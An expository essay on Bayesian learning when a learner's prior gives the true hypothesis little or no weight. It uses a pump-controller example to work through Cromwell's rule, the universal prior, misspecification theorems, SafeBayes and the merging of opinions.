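# When a learned world model gives the true hypothesis almost no prior probability

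## Priors, world models and the ways a true hypothesis can be left out

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works, gives each one a probability, and revises those probabilities as observations arrive. Much of the theory of how an ideal agent should learn starts from this picture. Observations can only move probability among hypotheses that had some at the outset. A learner whose starting probabilities exclude the truth is *misspecified*. Statisticians routinely use misspecified models, since no model of rainfall or of an epidemic is exactly right, and the harm is often small. It can be much larger when the learner is an AI system that acts on its own predictions, because a possibility that the system gives no probability has no influence on its actions, however dangerous that possibility may be.

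### The pump and its failure rate

For example, a waterworks might use a controller, a small computer, to run a pump in cycles. The pump actually fails in 20% of cycles, independently from one cycle to the next. The controller's software gives weight to only two failure rates, 1% and 5%.

Each of those rates is a *hypothesis*, an account of how the world works that is complete enough to give a probability to each possible observation. "The pump fails independently in 5% of cycles" qualifies because it gives a probability for two failures in ten cycles, which "the pump is unreliable" does not. The *prior* is the probability the controller gives each hypothesis before it sees the evidence in question, here one half for each rate. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed evidence under a hypothesis, so a single failure has a likelihood of 0.05 under one hypothesis and 0.01 under the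 other. The *posterior* is the probability of each hypothesis after the evidence, and it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

Bayes' rule is easiest to use in its odds form, which compares two hypotheses and lets everything else cancel:

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}$$

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose a controller starts with even odds between a 5% and a 1% failure rate for a pump, and the pump then fails in two of ten cycles. Each failure multiplies the odds in favor of the 5% rate by five, and each successful cycle multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Together, the ten cycles multiply the odds by about 18, which leaves the controller 95% sure of the 5% rate. The arithmetic is correct, but the pump's real failure rate is 20%.

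The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes the same operation as zeroing and rescaling. The probabilities of possibilities that contradict the evidence become zero, and the rest are multiplied by a common factor so that they sum to one again. Surprising evidence can greatly raise a hypothesis's probability this way, the entry notes, "unless it is zero to begin with".

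### World models, support and the size of the evidence

A *world model* is whatever a system uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. The controller's world model contains the two failure rates, and it might also contain estimates of how fast the tank drains while the pump is off or how double speed would affect the bearings. Predictions about the effects of its actions matter most for safety, because the controller chooses what to do by comparing them.

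The *support* of a prior is the set of hypotheses that the prior does not exclude. For the controller, these are 1% and 5%. With a finite list, excluding a hypothesis means giving it probability zero, but this definition doesn't work for a prior spread over a continuous range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who spreads her belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin. Her probability that the bias lies in some interval equals the length of the interval. The claim that the coin is exactly fair covers an interval of length zero, so it has probability zero, yet she has not ruled out a fair coin. The usual remedy is to count a value as in the support when every interval around it, however narrow, has positive probability. If the controller had an even prior over all rates from 0 to 100%, it would put 2% of its belief between 19% and 21%, and the true rate would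 be in its support. An even prior over rates from 0 to 10% would exclude the true rate, even though it covers infinitely many hypotheses.

One *nat* of evidence multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by e, about 2.72, and nats from independent observations add. A pump failure favours the 20% rate over the 5% rate by a factor of four, which is 1.39 nats. A successful cycle favours the 5% rate by 0.17 nats.

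The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler, who introduced it in 1951) is the average evidence per observation, in nats, for the true distribution P against another one, Q:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The pump fails in one cycle in five, so the 20% rate gains on average 0.2 × 1.39 − 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.14 nats per cycle on the 5% rate, and 0.43 on the 1% rate. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the pump really failed in 5% of cycles, the 5% rate would gain only 0.09 nats per cycle on the 20% rate. The divergence is infinite when Q gives probability zero to something that does happen, so a single failure rules out the hypothesis that the pump never fails.

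Evidence is rarely that conclusive, and a hypothesis that the available evidence has not ruled out is a *live hypothesis*. The 20% failure rate is still live after ten cycles without a failure, because at that rate such a run has a probability of 11%, which is low but not extraordinary.

### Five controllers that miss the true rate

Controllers can assign the 20% rate little or no weight for different reasons, and whether running the pump longer will help depends on the reason.

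In the first case, an engineer considers the 20% rate, judges that no pump in service could be that bad, and sets its prior to exactly zero. Because zero times any likelihood is zero, the controller would still give that rate zero probability after a thousand failures in a row, unless somebody changed the prior.

A more cautious engineer gives the 20% rate a prior probability of one in a million and splits the rest evenly between 1% and 5%. The true rate now starts about 13.1 nats behind the 5% rate and gains 0.14 nats per cycle, so on average it catches up after about 94 cycles. With enough evidence, this controller does learn the true rate, but whether it learns in time depends on the plant. If the third failure floods the building, the flood will come at around cycle 15, before the controller has learned anything useful.

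Suppose instead that the pump fails so often because a cracked inlet seal lets in air, and that nobody involved in the design ever thought of cracked seals. The hypothesis then has no prior at all. Under Bayes' rule, this has the same effect as a prior of zero, so observing more cycles is equally useless. The omission is harder for the people in charge to correct, though, because an engineer who could notice a mistaken zero on a list can't notice a hypothesis that nobody wrote down. A strange enough record of failures may prompt someone to open the housing and look for a new explanation, but that search is separate from Bayesian updating.

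In *Memo on the grain of truth problem*, Sempere argues from experience as a professional forecaster that the omission of true hypotheses may be systematic, because a single forecaster has much less computing power than all the people whose behaviour he is trying to predict. His examples include nuclear weapons as seen from 1900, and Prigozhin's march on Moscow followed by his decision to stop. He does not think that listing possibilities more diligently solves the problem, because exhaustive lists become messy or stay too abstract, and real events fall on the boundaries between categories. He thinks watching the world closely for new hypotheses works better, though it has drawbacks. His evidence is a handful of anecdotes chosen because they were surprising, so it shows that forecasters sometimes omit the true hypothesis but gives little indication of how often.

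A fourth controller starts with a good prior, which gives a third each to failure rates of 1%, 5% and 20%. But it can store only two hypotheses in the long run, so after the first ten cycles it deletes the least probable one. By bad luck, those ten cycles pass without a failure. The posterior is then 56% for the 1% rate, 37% for the 5% rate and 7% for the true rate of 20%, so the controller deletes the true hypothesis. From then on, it behaves exactly like a controller that never had the 20% rate on its list. An auditor who read the prior would find nothing wrong with it, because the fault lies in the approximation. Later cycles cannot undo the deletion unless the software can restore a discarded hypothesis and score it on the old record. Any system that cannot keep all its hypotheses needs a rule for discarding some, and so risks discarding the true one.

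If the same controller had a larger memory, it would also assign the true 20% failure rate a probability of 7% after the same ten lucky cycles. In this case, 7% is the correct response to a misleading run. If the next forty cycles bring a typical eight failures, the probability of the 20% rate rises to 98%.

At the tenth cycle, these last two controllers are hard to tell apart by their predictions. The one that deleted the true rate gives a 2.6% chance of failure on the next cycle, and the one that kept it gives 3.8%. Both estimates are far too low. To find out which controller can recover, an observer has to see how the estimates change once failures begin.

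### Cromwell's rule and the grain of truth

The obvious way to avoid the first kind of error is to follow what the statistician Dennis Lindley called *Cromwell's rule*, which is to avoid prior probabilities of 0 and 1 except for statements that are logically false or logically true. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's letter of August 1650 to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland, in which he begged its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example is that we should leave a small probability, perhaps one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese, because otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change our minds.

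Philosophers call a close relative of the rule Regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument for it that dates back to Kemeny and Shimony in 1955. Someone who violates Regularity will find a set of bets acceptable even though it cannot win and might lose. For instance, the engineer who gave the 20% rate zero probability should see nothing wrong with a bet that loses £100 if the rate is 20% and pays nothing otherwise. It is debatable whether this is a serious failing, since the engineer is not certain to lose anything.

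Ordinary updating treats each observation as certain, so it gives probability zero to the observation not having happened. A faulty sensor that reports "no failure" can therefore introduce zeros even if the prior had none. Defenders of Regularity respond with Jeffrey conditionalization, a form of updating that lets the probability of the report change without going all the way to 0 or 1.

Cromwell's rule is sound but limited as practical advice. It does not specify how much probability a far-fetched hypothesis should get, and people can apply it to hypotheses nobody has thought of only by reserving some probability for "something else".

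The rule is meant to ensure a *grain of truth*, which means that the true hypothesis has positive prior probability, however small. Machine learning researchers call this condition *realizability*. "Grain of truth" is a term from game theory. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who start an infinitely repeated game with beliefs about one another's strategies. If those beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, Bayesian updating eventually leads to accurate predictions of play.

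*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that realizability is harder to meet in games. For a single learner facing nature, realizability may be unrealistic, but assuming it usually creates no contradiction. In a game, each player's strategy depends on what that player believes about the others, so assuming that everyone's beliefs include the truth about everyone else can lead to a contradiction. For example, two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot both win by predicting each other's moves.

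A prior satisfies the grain of truth condition if it gives the true hypothesis any positive probability, whether that is one in a million or one in a million to the hundredth power. The condition therefore separates the controller that can learn the 20% rate from the one that cannot, but it doesn't guarantee that the first controller will learn the rate before the flood.

### The universal prior

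Someone who follows Cromwell's rule may want a prior that gives the true hypothesis positive probability, whatever the world turns out to be. Bayesians usually hold that no such prior exists, because coherence doesn't constrain the prior and every prior builds in assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others. Ray Solomonoff proposed an exception in 1964.

The *universal prior* is a prior over all computable hypotheses that gives shorter programs more weight. The simplest way to picture it, found in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is to take a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) and feed it a program written by tossing a fair coin for every bit. The prior probability of a sequence of observations x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. A given program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2 to the power −ℓ, so

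$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs p that make the machine U print something starting with x, leaving out any program that merely adds bits to one already counted. A program may also use the remaining coin tosses as its own source of chance, so random processes are on the list as well as fixed patterns. The pump is there: "fail with probability 20% on each cycle" is a short program.

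*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also defines the universal prior as a weighted sum of hypotheses, each with a positive weight. This definition agrees with the coin-tossing one up to a constant factor. The universal prior is therefore an ordinary Bayesian prior with a very large support. If a computable process generates the data, the universal prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

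A predictor's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that a Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most −ln w nats, where w is the hypothesis's prior weight. For a weight of one in a million, that is 13.8 nats. The bound holds on any sequence, with no assumption about the source of the data.

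This removes the zero priors, at least for computable hypotheses, but the true hypothesis can still have a very small prior. Each extra bit of program halves the prior, and in the pump example each halving takes about five more cycles of evidence to offset. If the true failure process takes 40 bits more to describe than the 5% rate, offsetting its lower prior takes about 200 cycles. The number of bits depends on the choice of universal machine, of which there are infinitely many. Any two of them can simulate each other with a fixed number of extra bits, but that number can be large. Sterkenburg notes that for a particular sequence the ratio between the probabilities from two different machines can be "literally anything". A machine that needed 4,000 extra bits for the same pump would delay learning the true process by about 20,000 cycles.

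The larger obstacle is that no computer can use the universal prior. Hilary Putnam found the core of the argument in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg's version shows that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence. Given any prediction program, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step to get the probability of each possible next symbol, then writing down a symbol to which it gave a half or less. The sequence is computable because the program is, but the program never learns to predict it. In the waterworks, whatever software the controller runs, it would never learn to predict a computable pump that contains a copy of that software and is wired to fail exactly when the software gives failure a probability of a half or less.

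Solomonoff's construction avoids the contradiction by giving up computability. A program can approach the universal prior's value for a sequence from below, but a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and successive approximations of the ratio aren't guaranteed to improve. Sterkenburg's objection to running the approximation for a while and using the result seems decisive to me, because a computable rule for when to stop yields a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to that predictor too.

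Researchers disagree about whether even the class of all computable hypotheses is wide enough. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) holds that it includes essentially any conceivable natural environment. Sterkenburg answers that this is a substantive assumption about physics and is difficult to assess. Demski and Garrabrant offer a way around the dispute. The log-loss guarantee compares the universal prior with every computable predictor, so it can be read as assuming that all possible algorithms are computable, without assuming anything about the world. However, the guarantee covers only predictions. The existing proofs that an agent with this prior will *act* well do assume that the truth is in the prior's support.

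### An agent smaller than its world

Those proofs concern AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which uses the universal prior over environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI stands outside its world, like a person playing a video game, and is uncomputable, although every environment it considers is computable. An actual agent runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict.

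Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment, so it has no room for an exact model of it. Because the environment includes the agent, an exact model would have to contain a model of the agent as large as the agent itself. Bayesian learning starts with many complete hypotheses and narrows them down, but such an agent cannot hold even one. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this idea with a model in which the environment's dynamics simulate the agent within a finite part of the environment's state, so the environment necessarily has more capacity than any agent inside it.

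An agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions but be unable to work out what they imply, even though they fit on a few pages. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty. A controller could have exactly the right equations for the flow through a cracked seal but no time to solve them. It would then not know what failure rate its hypothesis predicts, so it would have no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule.

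Wyeth and Hutter examined a version of AIXI that treats itself as part of the world, modelling its actions and observations together as one sequence drawn from the universal prior. AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the true history lies outside the prior's support. Wyeth and Hutter then considered a very simple environment in which the agent observes nothing, each action is 0 or 1, and the reward equals the action. For some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule. However, an adversary chooses those actions, and they do not know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence by itself. Rescaling the universal prior so that its predicted probabilities sum to one restores learning in every deterministic environment.

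A more thorough repair uses *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the oracle themselves, and that answer at random where a definite answer would produce a paradox. With such an oracle, the agent and its environment are the same kind of object, and the agent can have a grain of truth about a world that contains it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach but acknowledge that it still requires unlimited computation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) similarly assumes that the agent has a grain of truth about the whole universe, including its own policy. It calls this assumption "a very powerful one" and derives from it agents that predict both themselves and one another consistently.

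These results rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that a given system will miss the hypothesis that matters for a given decision. A failure rate is a coarse hypothesis that leaves out water molecules and the controller's own circuits, yet it is complete enough for running a pump. The controller had ample memory for a third rate. It lacked the 20% rate because of choices about which rates to list and which to keep, and those choices would have been just as easy to get wrong on a much larger computer.

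## What Bayesian theory predicts when the truth has no weight or very little

A small prior on the truth costs a learner time, and the amount of time is easy to estimate. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with prior probability w and a single rival holds nearly all of the rest. The truth then starts about ln(1/w) nats behind. Each observation adds, on average, the KL divergence D between the true distribution and the rival's. The two hypotheses reach even odds after about

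$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/w)}{D}$$

observations. In the pump example, the true 20% rate gains 0.14 nats per cycle on the 5% rate, so overcoming a prior of one in a thousand takes about 49 cycles and a prior of one in a billion about 148. These are averages. For the larger of the two priors the standard deviation of the wait is about 30 cycles, so waits of 20 or 80 cycles are both ordinary.

The wait depends on the prior only through its logarithm, so making a prior of one in a thousand a million times smaller only triples the wait. The divergence matters much more. If the rival rate were 15% instead of 5%, the truth would gain only 0.009 nats per cycle, and a prior of one in a thousand would take about 760 cycles to overcome.

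Divergence is also an average over situations, and two hypotheses may disagree only in rare ones. Suppose a pump fails in 5% of ordinary cycles but in 90% of cycles during storms, and that one cycle in a thousand falls in a storm. Compared with the rival hypothesis "5% in all weather", the true hypothesis gains 2.4 nats on average in each storm cycle and nothing in ordinary cycles, so a learner could watch the pump for months without getting any closer to the truth. Starting from a prior of one in a thousand, the true hypothesis needs about 2,900 cycles, about three of them in storms, to become as probable as the rival.

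Even odds is a somewhat arbitrary threshold. A plant manager might stop the original pump as soon as the 20% rate reached a probability of 1%. From a prior of one in a thousand, that would take about 17 cycles instead of 49, which is still slightly too late to prevent the flood at around cycle 15.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, prove a version of the rule that holds for every possible sequence of observations. They assume a finite set of outcomes and a prior that isn't too thin anywhere on its support. Under these assumptions, the odds in favor of the hypotheses that fit the observed frequencies almost as well as the best one available, against all the others, grow at least exponentially. The rate depends on the gap in divergence, and the prior affects only a constant factor.

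### Where the posterior goes when the truth is excluded

If the true hypothesis has a prior of zero, the controller never assigns it any probability, but it still learns which of its wrong hypotheses is the least wrong. When cycles are independent, each cycle changes the log odds between two hypotheses by, on average, the difference between their divergences from the truth. The 5% rate therefore gains an average of 0.43 − 0.14 = 0.29 nats per cycle on the 1% rate. After 50 cycles with a typical ten failures, the controller's odds favour 5% over 1% by about two million to one.

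Those odds compare only the two rates on the list. If the pump really failed in 5% of cycles, only about one in 6,000 runs of 50 cycles would contain ten or more failures. The controller therefore assigns almost all its probability to a hypothesis that fits its own records badly, and it needs a separate test to detect the bad fit.

Berk (1966) proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a set he called the asymptotic carrier, which in modern terms consists of the hypotheses in the prior's support with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This set contains only the truth when the model is correct, but several hypotheses may tie when it is incorrect. Berk gave an example of such a tie in which the posterior never converges.

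A coin example in Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, makes it easy to see how this can happen. The coin is fair, but the learner considers only two hypotheses, a 20% and an 80% chance of heads, and gives each a prior of one half. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four and each tail divides them by four. After h heads and t tails, the log odds are

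$$\log_2\frac{P(0.8\mid \text{data})}{P(0.2\mid \text{data})}=2(h-t)$$

where each unit is a factor of two. Suppose 100 tosses give 55 heads and 45 tails, an unremarkable result for a fair coin. The log odds are then 20, and the learner is a million to one in favour of 80%. With 45 heads it would be a million to one in favour of 20%. A split at least this uneven, in one direction or the other, occurs in 37% of runs of 100 tosses.

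The two hypotheses are equally wrong, so all of this confidence comes from chance. The difference between the number of heads and tails is a random walk that keeps returning to zero, so the learner will swing forever between near-certainty of one hypothesis and near-certainty of the other. Learning made its forecasts worse, because before any data it weighted the two hypotheses equally and gave heads a probability of exactly one half, the correct value. These swings depend on the tosses being random. In a similar example from Fudenberg and colleagues, with biases of 1/4 and 3/4 and outcomes that strictly alternate, the odds never go beyond three to one.

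Exact ties are rare in practice, but near ties slow learning. If the coin's true chance of heads is 60%, then 80% is the closer hypothesis and the learner will eventually become sure of it. But after 50 tosses, there is still a 10% chance that the data don't favour it. If the true chance of heads were 80%, that 10% would fall to about two in a million.

Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point without assuming that the model is correct. Later work had to deal with much larger sets of hypotheses, such as all smooth curves that might relate one quantity to another. The central result is Theorem 2.1 of Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that at least one hypothesis lies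 at a finite divergence from it, so that the data cannot rule out every hypothesis. There is also a technical condition that keeps average likelihood ratios finite. The two main conditions concern a radius ε_n that shrinks as the number of observations n grows:

$$\Pi\big(B(\varepsilon_n)\big)\ \ge\ e^{-Ln\varepsilon_n^2},\qquad N_t(\varepsilon)\ \le\ e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}\quad\text{for all }\varepsilon>\varepsilon_n$$

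On the left, L is a constant and B(ε_n) contains the hypotheses whose divergence exceeds the minimum by at most ε_n², with a similar limit on how much the evidence against them varies. The prior Π must give this neighbourhood enough probability. The right-hand condition limits the model's complexity, measured by the number of convex sets of distributions (sets that contain every mixture of their members) needed to cover the hypotheses at a given distance from the closest one. Each set must be reliably distinguishable from the closest hypothesis using the data. If both conditions hold, the total posterior probability of hypotheses further than a fixed multiple of ε_n from the closest one goes to zero.

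In *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) construct cases in which the prior gives positive probability to every KL neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis, but the posterior still fails to concentrate there. Too little prior probability near the truth can cause the same failure even when the truth is in the prior's support. In the supplement to their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen attribute a well-known set of failures, which Diaconis and Freedman published in 1986, to this cause. In very large models, then, a small prior probability near the truth can delay learning or even prevent the posterior from ever reaching the truth.

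### When the closest hypothesis is good enough

The controller's estimate of a 5% failure rate, when the true rate is 20%, leads to the wrong choice in some decisions but not others. Suppose each failure costs £1,000, and running a backup pump alongside the main one prevents the damage. If the backup costs £30 per cycle, it is worth running whenever the failure rate exceeds 3%, so the controller runs it, as it would with the true rate. If the backup costs £100 per cycle, the threshold is 10%, so the controller leaves it off, and no further data will change that decision. The estimated loss is £50 per cycle on average, but the actual loss is £200.

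Sometimes the wrong part of a model doesn't affect the answer to the question. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wants to estimate a regression curve (the average of one quantity as a function of others) can assume normally distributed errors and still get the curve right when the errors have some other distribution. For linear regression, Grünwald and van Ommen list the tasks for which the KL-closest hypothesis is the right one to find. It has the smallest expected squared error of any hypothesis in the model, and its estimate of that error is correct.

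The guarantee no longer holds if the task changes. When the penalty for an error is proportional to its size instead of its square, the best forecast is the median instead of the mean. Suppose nine repairs in ten take one hour and the tenth takes 21, so the mean is three hours and the median is one. A normal distribution has the same mean and median, so a learner restricted to normal distributions will forecast three hours under either penalty.

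KL divergence also doesn't measure how much an error matters in practice. Suppose the earlier pump fails in 5% of ordinary cycles and 90% of storm cycles, but the list of hypotheses contains only "5% in all weather" and "7% in ordinary weather, 90% in storms". The second is far more useful for planning for storms, but the first is closer to the truth by 0.001 nats per cycle, because ordinary cycles are so common that a small error about them outweighs a huge error about storms. After 10,000 cycles, including ten storms, the controller will typically give odds of about 24,000 to one in favour of the first. The learning has worked exactly as Berk's theorem predicts, but the controller is unprepared for storms, the only dangerous situation it faces.

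### Failing to find even the closest hypothesis

Reasonable-looking learners can violate the conditions of the theorems above. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) describes a problem in which a Bayesian learner never finds the best hypothesis on its list, however much data it gets.

In Grünwald and Langford's problem, the hypotheses are classifiers, rules that assign each input to one of two classes. One good classifier makes mistakes on 20% of inputs, and infinitely many bad ones each make mistakes on nearly 36%. All of them have positive prior probability. Bayes' rule requires likelihoods, so Grünwald and Langford followed common practice and interpreted each classifier as the hypothesis that its answers are wrong with some fixed probability, the same for every input. That assumption is false in their problem, where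 slightly under 72% of inputs are hard and the rest are easy. Every bad classifier is right on all the easy inputs and guesses independently at random on the hard ones.

Among infinitely many guessers, some will have guessed correctly every time so far. After m inputs, about 0.72m of them hard, the first perfect record typically appears somewhere around position 2 to the power 0.72m on the list. The proof uses a prior that falls off slowly, roughly as one over the position, so this lucky classifier starts about 0.72m bits behind (a bit is a factor of two in the odds). The good classifier pays for its mistakes instead. For an error rate μ, the cost per input is

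$$H(\mu)=-\mu\log_2\mu-(1-\mu)\log_2(1-\mu)$$

which is 0.722 bits when μ is 20%. Provided that the share of hard inputs is a little below 0.722, the lucky classifier comes out ahead, and its lead grows with m. Its luck runs out on the next few hard inputs, but by then another classifier further down the list has a perfect record. The posterior moves from one bad classifier to the next for ever.

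The full Bayesian forecast, which averages over all classifiers, does no better in the limit. It is wrong on about 36% of inputs, while the good classifier is wrong on 20%. This gap of 16 percentage points is the largest that Grünwald and Langford proved possible. They did not rule out a larger one, since their upper bound shows only that the learner's average error rate in such a problem cannot stay above 72%. The prior and data contain enough information to find the good classifier, because a simple non-Bayesian rule finds it from them by choosing the classifier with the lowest guaranteed bound on its error rate.

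An infinite list of independent guessers would be unusual in practice, so Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in the published version of their paper, looked for the same problem in linear regression, one of the most widely used methods in statistics. The learner predicts a number Y from up to 50 measured quantities, or covariates. It averages over 51 models. The first uses no covariates, the second uses the first covariate, the third uses the first two, and so on. Each model assumes that the variance of the noise in Y is the same for all values of the covariates.

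In the experiment with a correct model, Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four covariates, plus noise with variance 1/40. In the experiment with a wrong model, each data point has a 50% chance of having all covariates and Y equal to exactly zero. Otherwise it follows the same equation, with the noise variance doubled to 1/20 so that the average stays at 1/40. The noise variance therefore differs between points, while under every hypothesis it is constant. The KL-closest hypothesis still uses the true equation, with the correct four covariates and coefficients, and the model containing it has substantial prior probability.

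Ordinary Bayesian inference did very well with the correct model, but with the wrong one the posterior moved to models with far too many covariates, even though the extra points lie exactly on the line the learner should find. Up to about 100 data points, the squared error was around three times that of the best hypothesis, and the learner was overconfident about its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the number of covariates from 50 to 100, although the correct equation still used only four. They infer that with infinitely many covariates it would never recover, but they did not prove this.

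This result is consistent with the log-loss bound described in the previous section, under which a Bayesian mixture can never do much worse than the best hypothesis in it, because the bound applies to the mixture as a whole. For example, many regression lines can all pass near zero at the origin and disagree elsewhere. Their average gives a forecast that is narrow at the origin and wide elsewhere. This resembles the true pattern of noise, which no single hypothesis on the list can produce. The mixture therefore achieves an excellent log loss even though its components are individually poor, and the line it predicts is also poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. After about 90 points in one run, the mixture was ahead of the best single hypothesis by more than 30 nats. If the prior and model had been right, a lead that large would have had a probability below one in ten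 trillion.

Hypercompression is possible only when some mixture of hypotheses is closer to the truth than the best single one. Grünwald and van Ommen call the misspecification bad in such cases and benign otherwise. The pump controller's case is benign because any mixture of 1% and 5% gives a failure rate between the two, which is no closer to 20% than 5% is. The fair coin is a bad case because an even mixture of 20% and 80% gives exactly 50%.

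Grünwald and van Ommen describe their wrong-model experiment as "evilly chosen". The effect was smaller when the easy points had a little noise, and one commonly recommended prior removed it until they increased the share of easy points. But they also cite preliminary work by de Heide, who found the same overfitting in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in London air pollution data. Several standard alternatives to Bayesian model selection, including forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments. There is good evidence that this kind of overfitting can happen with ordinary models and real data, but little evidence of how often it does.

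### SafeBayes: giving the data less weight

The proposed repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior:

$$\text{posterior}\ \propto\ \text{prior}\times\text{likelihood}^{\,\eta}$$

When η is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and when η is 0, the learner ignores the data. For values in between, each observation counts as a fraction η of its usual evidence. With η at 0.1, the learner that saw 55 heads and 45 tails would give odds of four to one instead of a million to one.

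Caution is only part of why this helps. Grünwald and van Ommen show that, when η is below a critical value, the modified rule gives the same posterior as ordinary updating on a different set of hypotheses. These are reweighted versions of the originals, and the version that corresponds to the KL-closest hypothesis is the true distribution itself. The artificial model is therefore correctly specified, and the usual convergence results apply to it. Nobody could write this model down in advance, since it depends on the unknown truth, but the learner doesn't need to.

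The critical value depends on the truth too, so the learner has to estimate η from data. Treating η as another unknown and applying Bayes' rule to it fails, because this favours values that give the mixture a low log loss, including those at which hypercompression occurs. Grünwald's *SafeBayes* algorithm instead tries a grid of values, from 1 down to 1/256 in the main experiment. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the posterior from the points so far, and calculates the expected log loss of predicting the next point with a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior. It chooses the η with the smallest total. A posterior spread over bad hypotheses has a high expected loss by this measure, even if their average predicts well.

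In the regression experiments, SafeBayes did nearly as well as ordinary Bayes when the model was correct and far better when it was wrong. The theory behind it is less complete. The main proof assumes that likelihood ratios between hypotheses are bounded, which fails for normal distributions, and it applies to an average of the posteriors over time. The chosen η also depends on the order of the data, even when that order is arbitrary.

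SafeBayes also adds no hypotheses. At best it finds the closest one on the list, so the pump controller would still end up at 5%. It also slows learning when the truth is on the list with a small prior, because the wait in the formula at the start of this section becomes ln(1/w)/(ηD). In one of the regression examples, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4. With that η, a pump controller with a prior of one in a thousand on the true rate would have to wait about 124 cycles instead of 49.

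### Merging of opinions and the certainty of success

Most of the results so far assume independent observations. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 does without that assumption. Let P be the true distribution over infinite sequences of observations and Q the learner's. Suppose that Q gives positive probability to every event to which P does, a condition called absolute continuity. Then, with P-probability one,

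$$\sup_A\big|P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)-Q(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big|\ \to\ 0$$

where A ranges over all events, including those about the infinite future. The learner's forecasts *merge* with the true probabilities. A grain of truth is enough to meet the condition: if the true hypothesis has prior weight w, then Q gives every event at least w times its true probability. This is the theorem behind Kalai and Lehrer's result about players in repeated games. It comes with no deadline, so the formula for the wait still matters.

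The controller with only 1% and 5% on its list fails the absolute continuity condition. The event "in the long run, the pump fails in 20% of cycles" has a true probability of one, but the controller's prior gives it a probability of zero. A uniform prior over all rates from 0 to 100% also fails the condition, because it gives any exact long-run frequency a probability of zero. A learner with that prior still makes forecasts for the next cycle that converge to 20%, so absolute continuity isn't necessary for good short-run forecasts.

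The theorem also applies to two learners, with one learner's probabilities taking the place of the true ones. Philosophers have often used it to explain how people with different priors come to agree, but agreement doesn't show that they are right. For example, two pump controllers that start with different probabilities for 1% and 5% will come to agree, and both will be wrong about the pump.

A related result concerns what a learner expects of itself. Lévy's Upward Theorem, from 1937, implies that a Bayesian must give probability one to the claim that her beliefs about any well-defined question will converge to the truth as evidence accumulates. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this is a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because it makes "a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory". ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

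Belot's argument concerns questions that no finite amount of data can settle, such as whether the pump will eventually stop failing for good. He considers learners who are open-minded about such a question, meaning that whatever they have seen, some continuation of the record would raise their probability for "yes" to at least one half, and another would bring it below one half. We can therefore build a record that defeats such a learner by adding successful cycles until the learner leans towards yes, then failures until it leans towards no, and repeating this without end. Its beliefs never settle. Records that defeat the learner are typical in the topological sense, because the set of records on which it succeeds is *meager*, which roughly means negligible. The learner must nonetheless assign probability one to its own success.

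One response questions the topological notion of size. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, points out that the set of sequences in which heads make up half of the tosses in the long run is also meager, though a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. Anyone who expected topologically typical sequences would have to expect the frequency of heads never to settle down. This seems a good reason not to read Belot's result as a prediction of failure, but it is a weaker answer to his actual complaint, that the learner cannot give failure any positive probability.

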